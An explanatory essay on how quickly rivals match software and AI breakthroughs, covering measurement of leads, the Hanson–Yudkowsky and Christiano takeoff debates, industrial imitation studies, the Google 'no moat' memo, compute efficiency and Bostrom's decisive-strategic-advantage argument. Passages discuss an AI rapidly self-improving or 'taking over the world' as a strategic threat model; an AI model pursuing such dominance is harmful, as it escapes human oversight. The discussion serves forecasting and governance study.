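# How fast rivals match software breakthroughs, and how long an algorithmic lead lasts

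## What an algorithmic lead is and how to measure one

An algorithmic lead is an advantage one developer holds over its rivals because it has better methods, rather than more computing power or data. Such leads appear wherever programs compete at a task that can be scored, as do chess and Go engines, the solvers airlines use to schedule crews, and the language models behind chatbots. When one developer shows a better method, its rivals try to match it, which can take months or years, and occasionally none succeed. Companies care how long a lead lasts because it limits how long they can charge more for a better product. Some researchers who study advanced AI also care because they think a developer far enough ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

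Any estimate of how long an algorithmic lead lasts depends on how the lead is measured, and different methods can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

### Methods, compute and data

A better system can come from a better algorithm, more compute (the amount of calculation a developer uses to train or run it), or more and better data. Algorithms spread more easily than compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on governing AI through its hardware, describes compute as rival, because a chip that one user occupies is not free for another, and excludable, because whoever holds the chip can keep others off it. Even a hacker who breaks into a data centre loses the use of it once the owner notices. A published algorithm is largely neither, because anyone can copy the paper at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the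 copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The paper makes the same point about published data, which can be copied as easily as a published method. Algorithms differ from unpublished data because knowing a method is nearly the same as having it. Learning that a competitor trained on ten million medical records doesn't give a rival those records. In 2022, by contrast, DeepMind researchers published a rule, only a few lines long, for matching a language model's size to the amount of text it is trained on. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies from the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates that following the rule cuts the compute cost of a model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, to about a third.

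Using a method can still be expensive. Meta completed the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, a model called OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by the difficulty of finding people who had trained models at that scale. It also found that most of the insights were public and that the training text cost little by comparison. Most of the 23-month delay was therefore not an algorithmic lead.

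Nearly every comparison of finished systems suffers from the same confusion. Isolating the part of a lead that comes from methods requires measuring how much better the leader does with the same compute, or how much more compute the follower needs for the same result. Outsiders can rarely measure either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had no training compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in its May 2026 table, though these were among the strongest models then available.

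### Four dates in the life of a breakthrough

A developer first gets a method working in private. Later it shows a result, such as a match, a benchmark score, or a public demonstration. It may then describe the method in a paper, and it may release the code or, for a neural network, the weights, which are the trained parameters needed to run it. Two of these steps can happen on the same day, and the developer may never publish a paper or release the code.

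The matching lag is the time from the day a developer first shows a result to the day a rival equals it. Outsiders can see the starting date, which is also when rivals learn that the result is possible. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and hardware for a model like GPT-3, and seemed to lack mainly the insight that one would be so useful.

The measured lag depends on the starting date. Suppose a developer gets a method working in January, shows a result in July, publishes a paper the next January and releases code that July, and a rival catches up that October. The rival took 21 months from the day the method first worked, 15 from the first public result, nine from the paper and three from the code. Someone could use the three-month figure to argue that leads are short, or the 21-month figure to argue that they last. Both figures are correct,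 but the 21 months measure how long the developer had the method to itself, while the three months measure how long a competent team takes to adopt working code.

The rival's training and publication dates can also differ, which widens the range of estimates. DeepMind trained Gopher, a better language model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published. But Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner, which would make the lag eleven months. It also estimates that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months, so comparing publication dates alone would give a lag of at least sixteen months.

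The measured length of a lead also depends on what counts as a match. Rethink Priorities counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original, was trained from scratch, and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. By that definition, GPT-3 was replicated after 23 months, but a rival had built a better model after seven.

### How rivals catch up

Replication means deliberately rebuilding a method from what is known about it, which may be a full paper or only a demonstration. In independent rediscovery, a rival reaches the same method without learning it from the first discoverer, often because both built on the same earlier work. A rival can also hire the people who developed the method, who bring know-how that papers leave out. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so the follower gains some of the leader's ability without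 learning its method. Finally, a rival can steal the code, weights or description of the method by breaking into the leader's computers or through an insider.

The routes become available at different times. Theft and hiring are possible as soon as the method works in private, and rediscovery never needs anything from the leader. Distillation is possible only once outsiders can use the model. Replication gets easier as the leader discloses more, though it is seldom exact in practice. Nine of the models in the Rethink Priorities study came from what it calls incremental research, in which a team makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.

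The study found little sign of independent rediscovery. It estimated that rediscovery would have taken six months if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, with a 90% confidence interval of one to eighteen months. This estimate is a guess about a counterfactual, and the interval includes both a trivial lead and a substantial one. The study left out espionage and staff leaks because they did not seem to have mattered up to then, though a successful theft is the kind of event a public record would miss.

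### Points behind and months behind

Two common measures of how far a follower trails are the difference in score today and the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. An invented example shows how these measures can diverge. A leader gains one point a month on a test, speeds up to five points a month for ten months, then drops back to one.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Points behind | Months behind |
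|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten months later | 150 | 130 | 20 | 4 |
| Twenty months later | 160 | 152 | 8 | 8 |

During the fast stretch, the gap in points doubles, but the gap in months falls by more than half because the leader passed 130 only four months earlier. During the slow stretch, the follower closes most of the gap in points but falls further behind in months. The gap in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the leader's recent speed, so it shrinks whenever the leader accelerates, even if the follower is losing ground on every test.

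Real measurements show gaps in both time and score. Most of them compare closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes the release date of each leading open-weight model and subtracts the earliest date on which a closed model had scored as high. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind on that measure. It scored 51 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, while the best closed model scored 60.

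The measured lead also depends on the choice of index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a 2026 forum post, redrew the same kind of chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, and got a visibly different curve. The rule for a tie matters too. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted a tie if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

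All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Strictly, a clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long to make that progress as the leader did. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores in January 2025, about 4.3 months later. Nobody could have known in September that OpenAI's lead on those tests was 4.3 months. The clock-time lead of today's best closed models can likewise only be forecast.

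A lead can also be measured in ideas, as the stock of useful methods that the leader has and the follower lacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, distinguished this idea lead from the clock-time lead in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, after he found that he had conflated the two in an earlier argument. In his toy model, developers discover ideas, and each developer's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If everyone keeps every discovery secret, each stock of ideas doubles every year, and the follower started a year late, the leader might have 200 ideas to the follower's 100, then 400 to 200 a year later, and 800 to 400 a year after that. The idea lead keeps growing while the clock-time lead stays at exactly one year. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto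 a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them widens, but they remain three seconds apart.

Secrecy is never that complete. If the leader makes only a tenth of its ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, the follower benefits from most of the same progress. The idea lead still grows a little, but the clock-time lead shrinks as the general pace picks up. A hundred secret ideas amount to a one-year lead when the follower gains a hundred ideas a year, and to about five weeks when it gains a thousand.

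### Biases that recur

Case studies of algorithmic leads are biased towards short lags because they overrepresent breakthroughs that rivals copied. A method that others matched has a name and a dated list of imitators, so lists of cases include it. A method that nobody matched has a start date but no end date, which makes it hard to tabulate, and a method that its owner never disclosed does not appear at all.

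Leaving out lags that are still running causes a related error. Suppose rivals matched one result after four months and another after six, while a third has stood unmatched for thirty. The finished cases average five months, which is far below the average for all three. The unfinished case belongs in the record as "at least thirty months". *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing the same, and it leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed. To keep the present comparable with the past, it files each lag under the date on which the follower caught up. As a result, a long lag appears on the chart only once it is over. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, sits at about ten months on one test because it reached a threshold that a closed model had crossed about ten months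 earlier, although the analysts thought the model itself was less than ten months behind.

Developers can also train their models for specific benchmarks, and followers seem to do it more. *How far behind are open models* put open-weight models four to six months behind in mid-2026 on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The private figure is probably the better guide to general ability, but it may overstate the gap. Testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them in slightly degraded form. Some of the private tests were also partly exposed to the closed developers, which would raise the leaders' scores. The analysts suspect that the gap on real work is wider than on any benchmark, but they label this as speculation.

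The first model over a threshold tends to have had a lucky test run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so luck more often moves the leader's date earlier and lengthens the measured lag. But Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When they hold one back, a chart of released models understates the lag by however long the better model has been running in-house.

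## The case that leads are short

Many people who study technological change expect rivals to match a breakthrough quickly. They argue that progress consists mostly of small improvements, that a slightly worse version of any impressive system already exists, and that firms can't keep technical knowledge to themselves for long. This view developed in debates about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, and much of its evidence comes from older industries.

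### Many small insights

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, debated "foom" on the blog Overcoming Bias. This was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. In the exchange, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson expected gradual change, like the spread of farming or industry. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander describes this position as the view that many people invent and improve technologies, and each invention gives others a starting point, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway.

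Hanson's case depends on how many ideas progress requires. He had made the point ten years earlier in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on a mailing list. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true, and inferred that progress depends on "lots of little insights which require years of reading and experience to accumulate".

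A lead tends to be smaller when progress depends on many small ideas instead of one big one. Suppose progress depends on one big idea, and each of two teams has an even chance of finding it this year. Half the time, exactly one team will have the idea by year's end, and it will be far ahead. Now suppose progress depends on a thousand small ideas, and each team has an even chance of finding each one. Both teams will find about 500, and their totals will typically differ by around 22, or 4% of what each team has.

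Hanson also expected the ideas to spread. During the debate he asked why, in an economy where firms and AIs could trade, one AI's innovations would not soon reach the others. If they spread, even a lucky team would not keep its 22 extra ideas to itself for long.

However, the two halves of Hanson's case are in tension. If progress comes from many small ideas, leads may be small but slow to close, because insights that take years of experience to accumulate are hard to copy from a paper. People still disagree about whether Hanson was right about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 as the sum of many small changes. Others reply that both models depend on one simple idea, the transformer architecture, and that GPT-4 owed much of its advantage to extra compute.

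### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. He therefore expected very capable systems to transform the world before extremely capable ones exist.

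This argument doesn't yet account for rivals, because the leader could build the worse version itself and keep it private, leaving everyone else as far behind as before. Christiano answers that money draws in competitors. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would only transform it, because that developer would collect six months of enormous profits. The leader therefore enters a field where others already have strong systems. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of one reader's personal notes, reconstructs the next step of his argument, in which the runners-up can resist the leader and soon reach its present level, but by then the leader has moved further ahead. On that reading, Christiano predicts that the leader will be only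 a short time ahead, though the same developer could stay in front for years.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky raised the case of a system that works only once someone tells its builders about a particular technique, such as batch normalisation, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens "all the time for individual AI projects" but not to the best systems, whose developers "have picked the low hanging fruit". He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had set the previous records, which produced a jump worth a few years of progress. He expected no opportunity for such a jump in a field that had already absorbed trillions of dollars of investment, but said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a field that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history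 then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also found no convincing reason to expect large jumps in AI more often than in other technologies, where they are very rare. The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain, and it considers the question open. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument, and Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

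Christiano's one concrete forecast about a lead has fared badly. In 2021 he guessed that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, would not keep its advantage, and he predicted that its shares would trail those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. In August 2026 Fortune reported, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that the company was still growing rapidly. Part of that growth comes from a general AI boom, which he expected. Nvidia's lead is also in hardware and its supporting software, so it is only weak evidence about how long algorithmic leads last.

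### Simultaneous discovery

Supporters can also point to how often people make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that such multiple discoveries are the norm. He thought many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would have had several if the others had not stopped work when they saw the first publication.

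One argument that leads are short is that a discovery becomes possible once the knowledge and tools it needs exist, so rivals who share that background are usually close to the same idea, even if the first discoverer tells them nothing. Language-model developers share much of that background because they hire from the same universities and read the same papers.

But "simultaneous" in this literature can mean a decade apart. Newton worked out calculus in the mid-1660s, and Leibniz did about ten years later. Darwin wrote out his theory in the 1840s and kept it largely private until Wallace wrote to him in 1858. A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out ideas that only one person had, so it can't show what share of ideas others were about to reach. The record is good evidence that most discoveries would have happened anyway, but weaker evidence that they would have happened within months.

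### How fast industrial firms copied one another

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly technical information leaked to their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of the product or process itself, including how it worked, within about a year.

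Rivals who know how a product works still have to make it. Mansfield had studied this step in 1981 with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, and he summarises the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They gathered data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. The researchers counted all costs from applied research to the start of marketing, and timed each imitation from the start of the imitator's research until its product went on sale. Imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

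The matching lag depends on when the rival starts. Suppose a firm begins research in month 0, decides in month 12 to develop a product and launches it in month 48. A rival that needs 70% as long will take about 34 months. If it waits for the launch, it will be 34 months behind. If it learns of the decision 15 months after it is made and starts at once, in month 27, it will launch in month 61, only 13 months behind. Leaks can therefore greatly shorten the lag even when imitation is slow.

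The averages also hide wide variation. For about half of the 48 products, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the original development time. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In many of those cases the innovator had know-how, gained from long experience with related products, that patents do not disclose. Patents gave little protection, raising the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, likewise start from evidence that patents fail to protect most innovations effectively. Innovators then have to recover their investment before others catch up.

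### Whether the industrial evidence applies to AI

A survey of ordinary industrial firms may be a poor guide to a few laboratories that guard their methods. Rivals can buy a chemical company's product and analyse it, but a closed language model gives users only answers, while the training method stays inside the company. In a review of why imitation takes time, the economist Scherer (2015) notes that secrecy protects a firm's internal processes better than its products. A training method is much closer to a process. Copying can also be expensive even when the knowledge is available. Scherer cites a 1987 study in which duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of the first developer's research budget in 86% of the industries surveyed.

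Other measures suggest slower diffusion too. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracked citations and found that the most common lag between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield found that major new techniques generally took more than ten years to reach all the large firms in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. But that figure measures how long the last large firm took to adopt a technique, and a lead ends when the first strong rival catches up.

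Some differences between AI laboratories and Mansfield's firms favour faster leaks in AI. His firms had good commercial reasons to keep secrets, and the secrets got out anyway. He also found that firms which spend heavily on research respond faster to other firms' developments, and AI laboratories spend heavily. Because only a few laboratories compete for the same specialists, one person who leaves can take a method to a direct rival.

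The surveys make it unlikely that a laboratory can keep a method secret for many years, but they don't support an estimate in months. A leak that takes a year is too slow to explain the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026, so rivals must have been learning from published work or leading models' outputs, or finding similar methods themselves.

### The "no moat" memo

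The best-known statement of this view from inside the industry is an internal Google memo circulated in April 2023, which Fortune (2023) attributed to Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. The memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, in language models. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad, who published it for the firm, wrote that they and the researchers they consulted disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

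Sernau's evidence was a series of models built on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, whose weights leaked on 3 March 2023. Ten days later Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. On 19 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train and which its makers described as roughly equal to Google's Bard. Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley, followed on 3 April. In more than half of comparisons, people preferred Koala's answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

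Sernau attributed much of this speed to low-rank adaptation, a way to modify a trained model with little computation. To modify a table of parameters with *d* rows and *d* columns, developers train two narrow tables of width *r* and add their product to the original. They train 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*², or about 65,000 instead of 16.8 million when *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8. People could do this on a laptop and share the small resulting file.

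He also thought secrecy was futile. Google's researchers regularly left for competitors, so he assumed those competitors knew everything Google knew. Institutions around the world were also building on one another's work and would find substitutes for whatever Google hid.

Sernau's expectation that free models would stay close to the best paid ones has held up fairly well, as the four-month lag suggests. Google also took his advice to publish the weights of small models, starting with its Gemma series in 2024. His commercial forecast has failed so far. He doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one of comparable quality existed, yet OpenAI's annual revenue run rate had passed US$40 billion by August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* in The Business Times. If the forecast failed because the free models never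 became comparable, then Sernau was wrong about quality, since he wrote that the best free models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT and would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance. In June 2026 the best open-weight model still trailed the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's index.

He also misjudged who would lead in open models. He called Meta the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its models for free. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi's new model had scored above GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. All three come from Chinese companies. He expected small models that hobbyists improve in quick steps to displace large ones, but they did not. The leading open-weight models come from companies that train large models themselves.

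The events of March 2023 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. More importantly, the outsiders started with weights that Meta had paid to train, and Vicuna's makers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The short gaps measure how quickly people can adapt a working model they already have, which is easier than matching a method that its owner has kept hidden.

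### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against short leads would be a result that well-funded rivals tried for years to match and couldn't. If rivals lack the money or don't care about the task, their failure to match a result isn't evidence either way. A lead that rested on one idea and vanished as soon as rivals learned it would count against Hanson's claim that progress consists of many small insights.

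Christiano's version is harder to test, because he expects jumps wherever few people have worked on a problem. Unless "few" is defined in advance, a defender could explain away any sudden breakthrough by saying that the field had been neglected. A fair test is a field where several large teams were already competing. If one of them suddenly gained several years' worth of progress on the others by changing its algorithm, with similar compute, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

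A rival matching a secret method within months is much stronger evidence that leads are short than a rival quickly adopting published code. The evidence is stronger still if the rival matched the secret method without hiring the leader's staff or training on the leader's outputs.

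## The case that a lead can last

People who expect some algorithmic leads to last give four reasons, any of which can be true while the others are false. A developer may keep an insight secret, and its rivals may not find it. It may own so much compute that it stays ahead even when everyone shares its methods. Its staff may know things that aren't in any paper. Or its lead may be short but come when progress is so fast that a few months settle the contest.

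### Hoarded insights

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had ever turned an advantage in computing into a lasting lead. He expected AI to go differently, partly because he expected "larger development gaps between projects due to a larger role for insights" (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson expected many small insights instead.

Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is narrower when competitors can learn about one another's work or share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list but disagreed with Hanson about how the factors apply to AI.

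Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive. Hanson took this as evidence that a few key insights are not enough. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's software did little to speed up its own improvement. Engelbart also had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose products he could not improve.

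Yudkowsky thought a leader could stay ahead without keeping many secrets. In 2008 every ambitious AI project had its own design, and programmers almost never bought knowledge that another system had learned and plugged it into theirs, because it was easier to relearn it from raw data. He expected improvements to one system's code to be just as hard to transfer. In a 2013 report he illustrated the point with two comparisons. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. But early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because a useful mutation in one species could not spread to the other.

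This part of Yudkowsky's case has weakened because most developers of language models now use some version of the transformer, so a method that helps one of them will often help the others. In 2013 he had already conceded that Hanson had a good argument for why designs might converge, and that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. He still thought it more likely that one project would pull ahead. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, judged that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with compute.

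Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a newer version of the argument in 2024 that does depend on secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, he claimed that guarding American developers' algorithmic secrets could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He started from an estimate that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. A rival cut off from one year of progress would therefore need about 3.2 times the leader's compute to keep up, rising to 10 times after two years and 100 times after four.

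The large multiples come from assuming a long lead. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and he converted those years into compute. At the same rate of progress, a four-month lead, which was the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026, would be equivalent to having only about 1.5 times the compute. His figures show how valuable a lead of several years would be, but they are not evidence that anyone will have one.

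He also thought extra compute might not be a substitute at all, because he expected developers to run short of training text, after which larger versions of the same models would stop improving. A rival without the next method would then be stuck, however many chips it owned.

Aschenbrenner argued that companies can keep such secrets, citing quantitative trading firms, which buy and sell using mathematical models. Several people told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. He thought only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. But AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell outsiders access to their models.

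Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories were failing to keep their secrets, and he predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. A rival that quickly matches an American method therefore proves him wrong only if it did so without a leak, and outsiders can rarely tell. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, found that he did better on computing and energy than on politics, where looser export controls and commercial deals went against the security response he had expected.

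### More compute

A developer with more compute can stay ahead even if it publishes everything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. It defines compute efficiency as how well a developer turns money spent on training compute into performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the algorithm turns those operations into a performance of *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Cheaper hardware raises *f*ₕ, and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

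An improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the largest spender too.

To see how the effects combine, suppose a leader trains with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10, and some valuable capability would take 200 units with today's methods. Both adopt every new algorithm on the day it appears. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93% on ImageNet halved every nine months, and this example assumes the same rate. The table converts each developer's compute into the amount that would give the same result with today's methods.

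| | Leader | Follower | Who has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 | Neither |
| Month 9 | 200 | 20 | Leader |
| Month 39 | 2,000 | 200 | Both |

The follower gains the capability through the access effect after 39 months. By then, the performance effect has given the leader ten times the effective compute the capability requires. The follower is 30 months late because the compute requirement must halve about 3.3 times to offset a tenfold gap in compute, and each halving takes nine months. If the requirement halved every three months instead, the follower would be ten months late, but the leader would still have ten times as much compute.

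This lead comes entirely from compute, not algorithms, because the follower used each new method at once. But compute affects how much an algorithmic lead helps. If the follower secretly finds a method three times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 30 units of compute and still trails the leader's 100. If the leader finds the method and keeps it secret, the follower has a thirtyfold gap to make up, which takes 44 months instead of 30.

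Like the basic model in Pilz and colleagues' paper, the example assumes that spending stays constant, everyone gets each improvement, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. The paper then relaxes all three assumptions. The largest developers have been doubling their spending on training compute every two years. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Large developers can also attract top researchers, which often lets them find improvements first, and they publish fewer of them. But some release their weights or sell access to their models, and a thief could steal the weights.

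The leader also loses its advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful improvement and smaller developers catch up. The leader keeps its advantage where people pay only for the best performer. In algorithmic trading, for example, a tiny advantage in speed can bring in large profits.

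The measured gaps are much shorter than the example suggests. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, a four-month lag means the leader has only about 1.4 times the follower's compute. Either the developers of the best open-weight models have nearly as much compute as the leaders, or efficiency is improving much faster than it did for image classifiers, or followers are getting help from the leaders' models and research. The leading companies rarely disclose their training compute, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributes.

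### Know-how that papers leave out

A rival with enough money for compute may still lack the skill to use it. Pilz and colleagues note that training on ever larger clusters of chips is a hard engineering problem, because bottlenecks can leave much of the hardware idle. A paper may describe a model's design without explaining how the team kept the cluster running. Similarly, a developer may report that it removed low-quality text from its training data, but to get the same result, a rival also needs the filters and the judgement used to choose them.

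Rivals also seldom learn about a leader's failed experiments. Suppose a method has ten plausible versions, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team trying them in random order will need 5.5 months on average. A rival that sees only the leader's result has to repeat this search, but if the leader publishes the version that worked, the rival needs only one month, and knowing what failed gives the leader little protection. That knowledge may still help the leader choose what to try next, even after it has published the current method.

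Aschenbrenner gives an example from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish them. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project had no published figure to check his result against, so it chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German effort, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered.

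Mansfield's work on imitation and the Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3 give this reason some support, because a lack of know-how or experienced staff held some imitators back. But Pilz and colleagues wrote that improvements in efficiency now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

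He also thought that someone could pass on many key algorithmic secrets in a short conversation, which doesn't fit well with the claim that know-how holds rivals back. The two claims may apply to different parts of the work, since one person can explain the idea behind a method in an hour, but a team may need months to make it work at scale. A single leak can therefore end a lead that rests on an idea, but a lead that rests on skill lasts until the rival has hired or trained enough people.

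### When a short lead is enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that even a short lead could be decisive. He argued that whether a leader gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond the combined ability of all humans. If the takeoff lasts days, a leader six months ahead finishes before its nearest rival starts. If it lasts decades, the same rival goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

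To estimate how far ahead a leader is likely to be, Bostrom compiled a table of strategically important technology races, with the year each country acquired each technology. These are the first two countries in each race.

| Technology | First | Second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year |
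| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | US, 1958 | 1 year |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | US, 1961 | Under 1 year |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | US, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Calendar years are a coarse measure of a lead. The first American satellite reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik, and the first American flew in space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin. The length of a lead also depends on what counts as a match. Gagarin orbited the Earth, which no American did until ten months later. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 used a different design from the American one and released less than a twentieth of the energy. The Soviet Union first tested a comparable design in 1955, three years after the US. For ballistic missiles, the choice of milestone can even change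 who was first. Bostrom's table has the US ahead, but *Are you really in a race?* dates the first successful Soviet test to 26 August 1957.

The table is a poor guide to software for two other reasons. First, most of these races were between two governments already working on the same technology, so a four-month gap between satellites shows that both were nearly ready, not that either could copy a satellite in four months. Second, building a bomb takes materials and plants that software doesn't need. The Soviet fission bomb was closer to a case of copying, because spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied details of the American design, but it still took four years, largely because the Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build plants to make plutonium. A software follower that lacks compute faces a similar obstacle, as Meta did when it copied GPT-3. The table is better evidence that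 strong rivals often run close together than of how long a secret method would stay unmatched.

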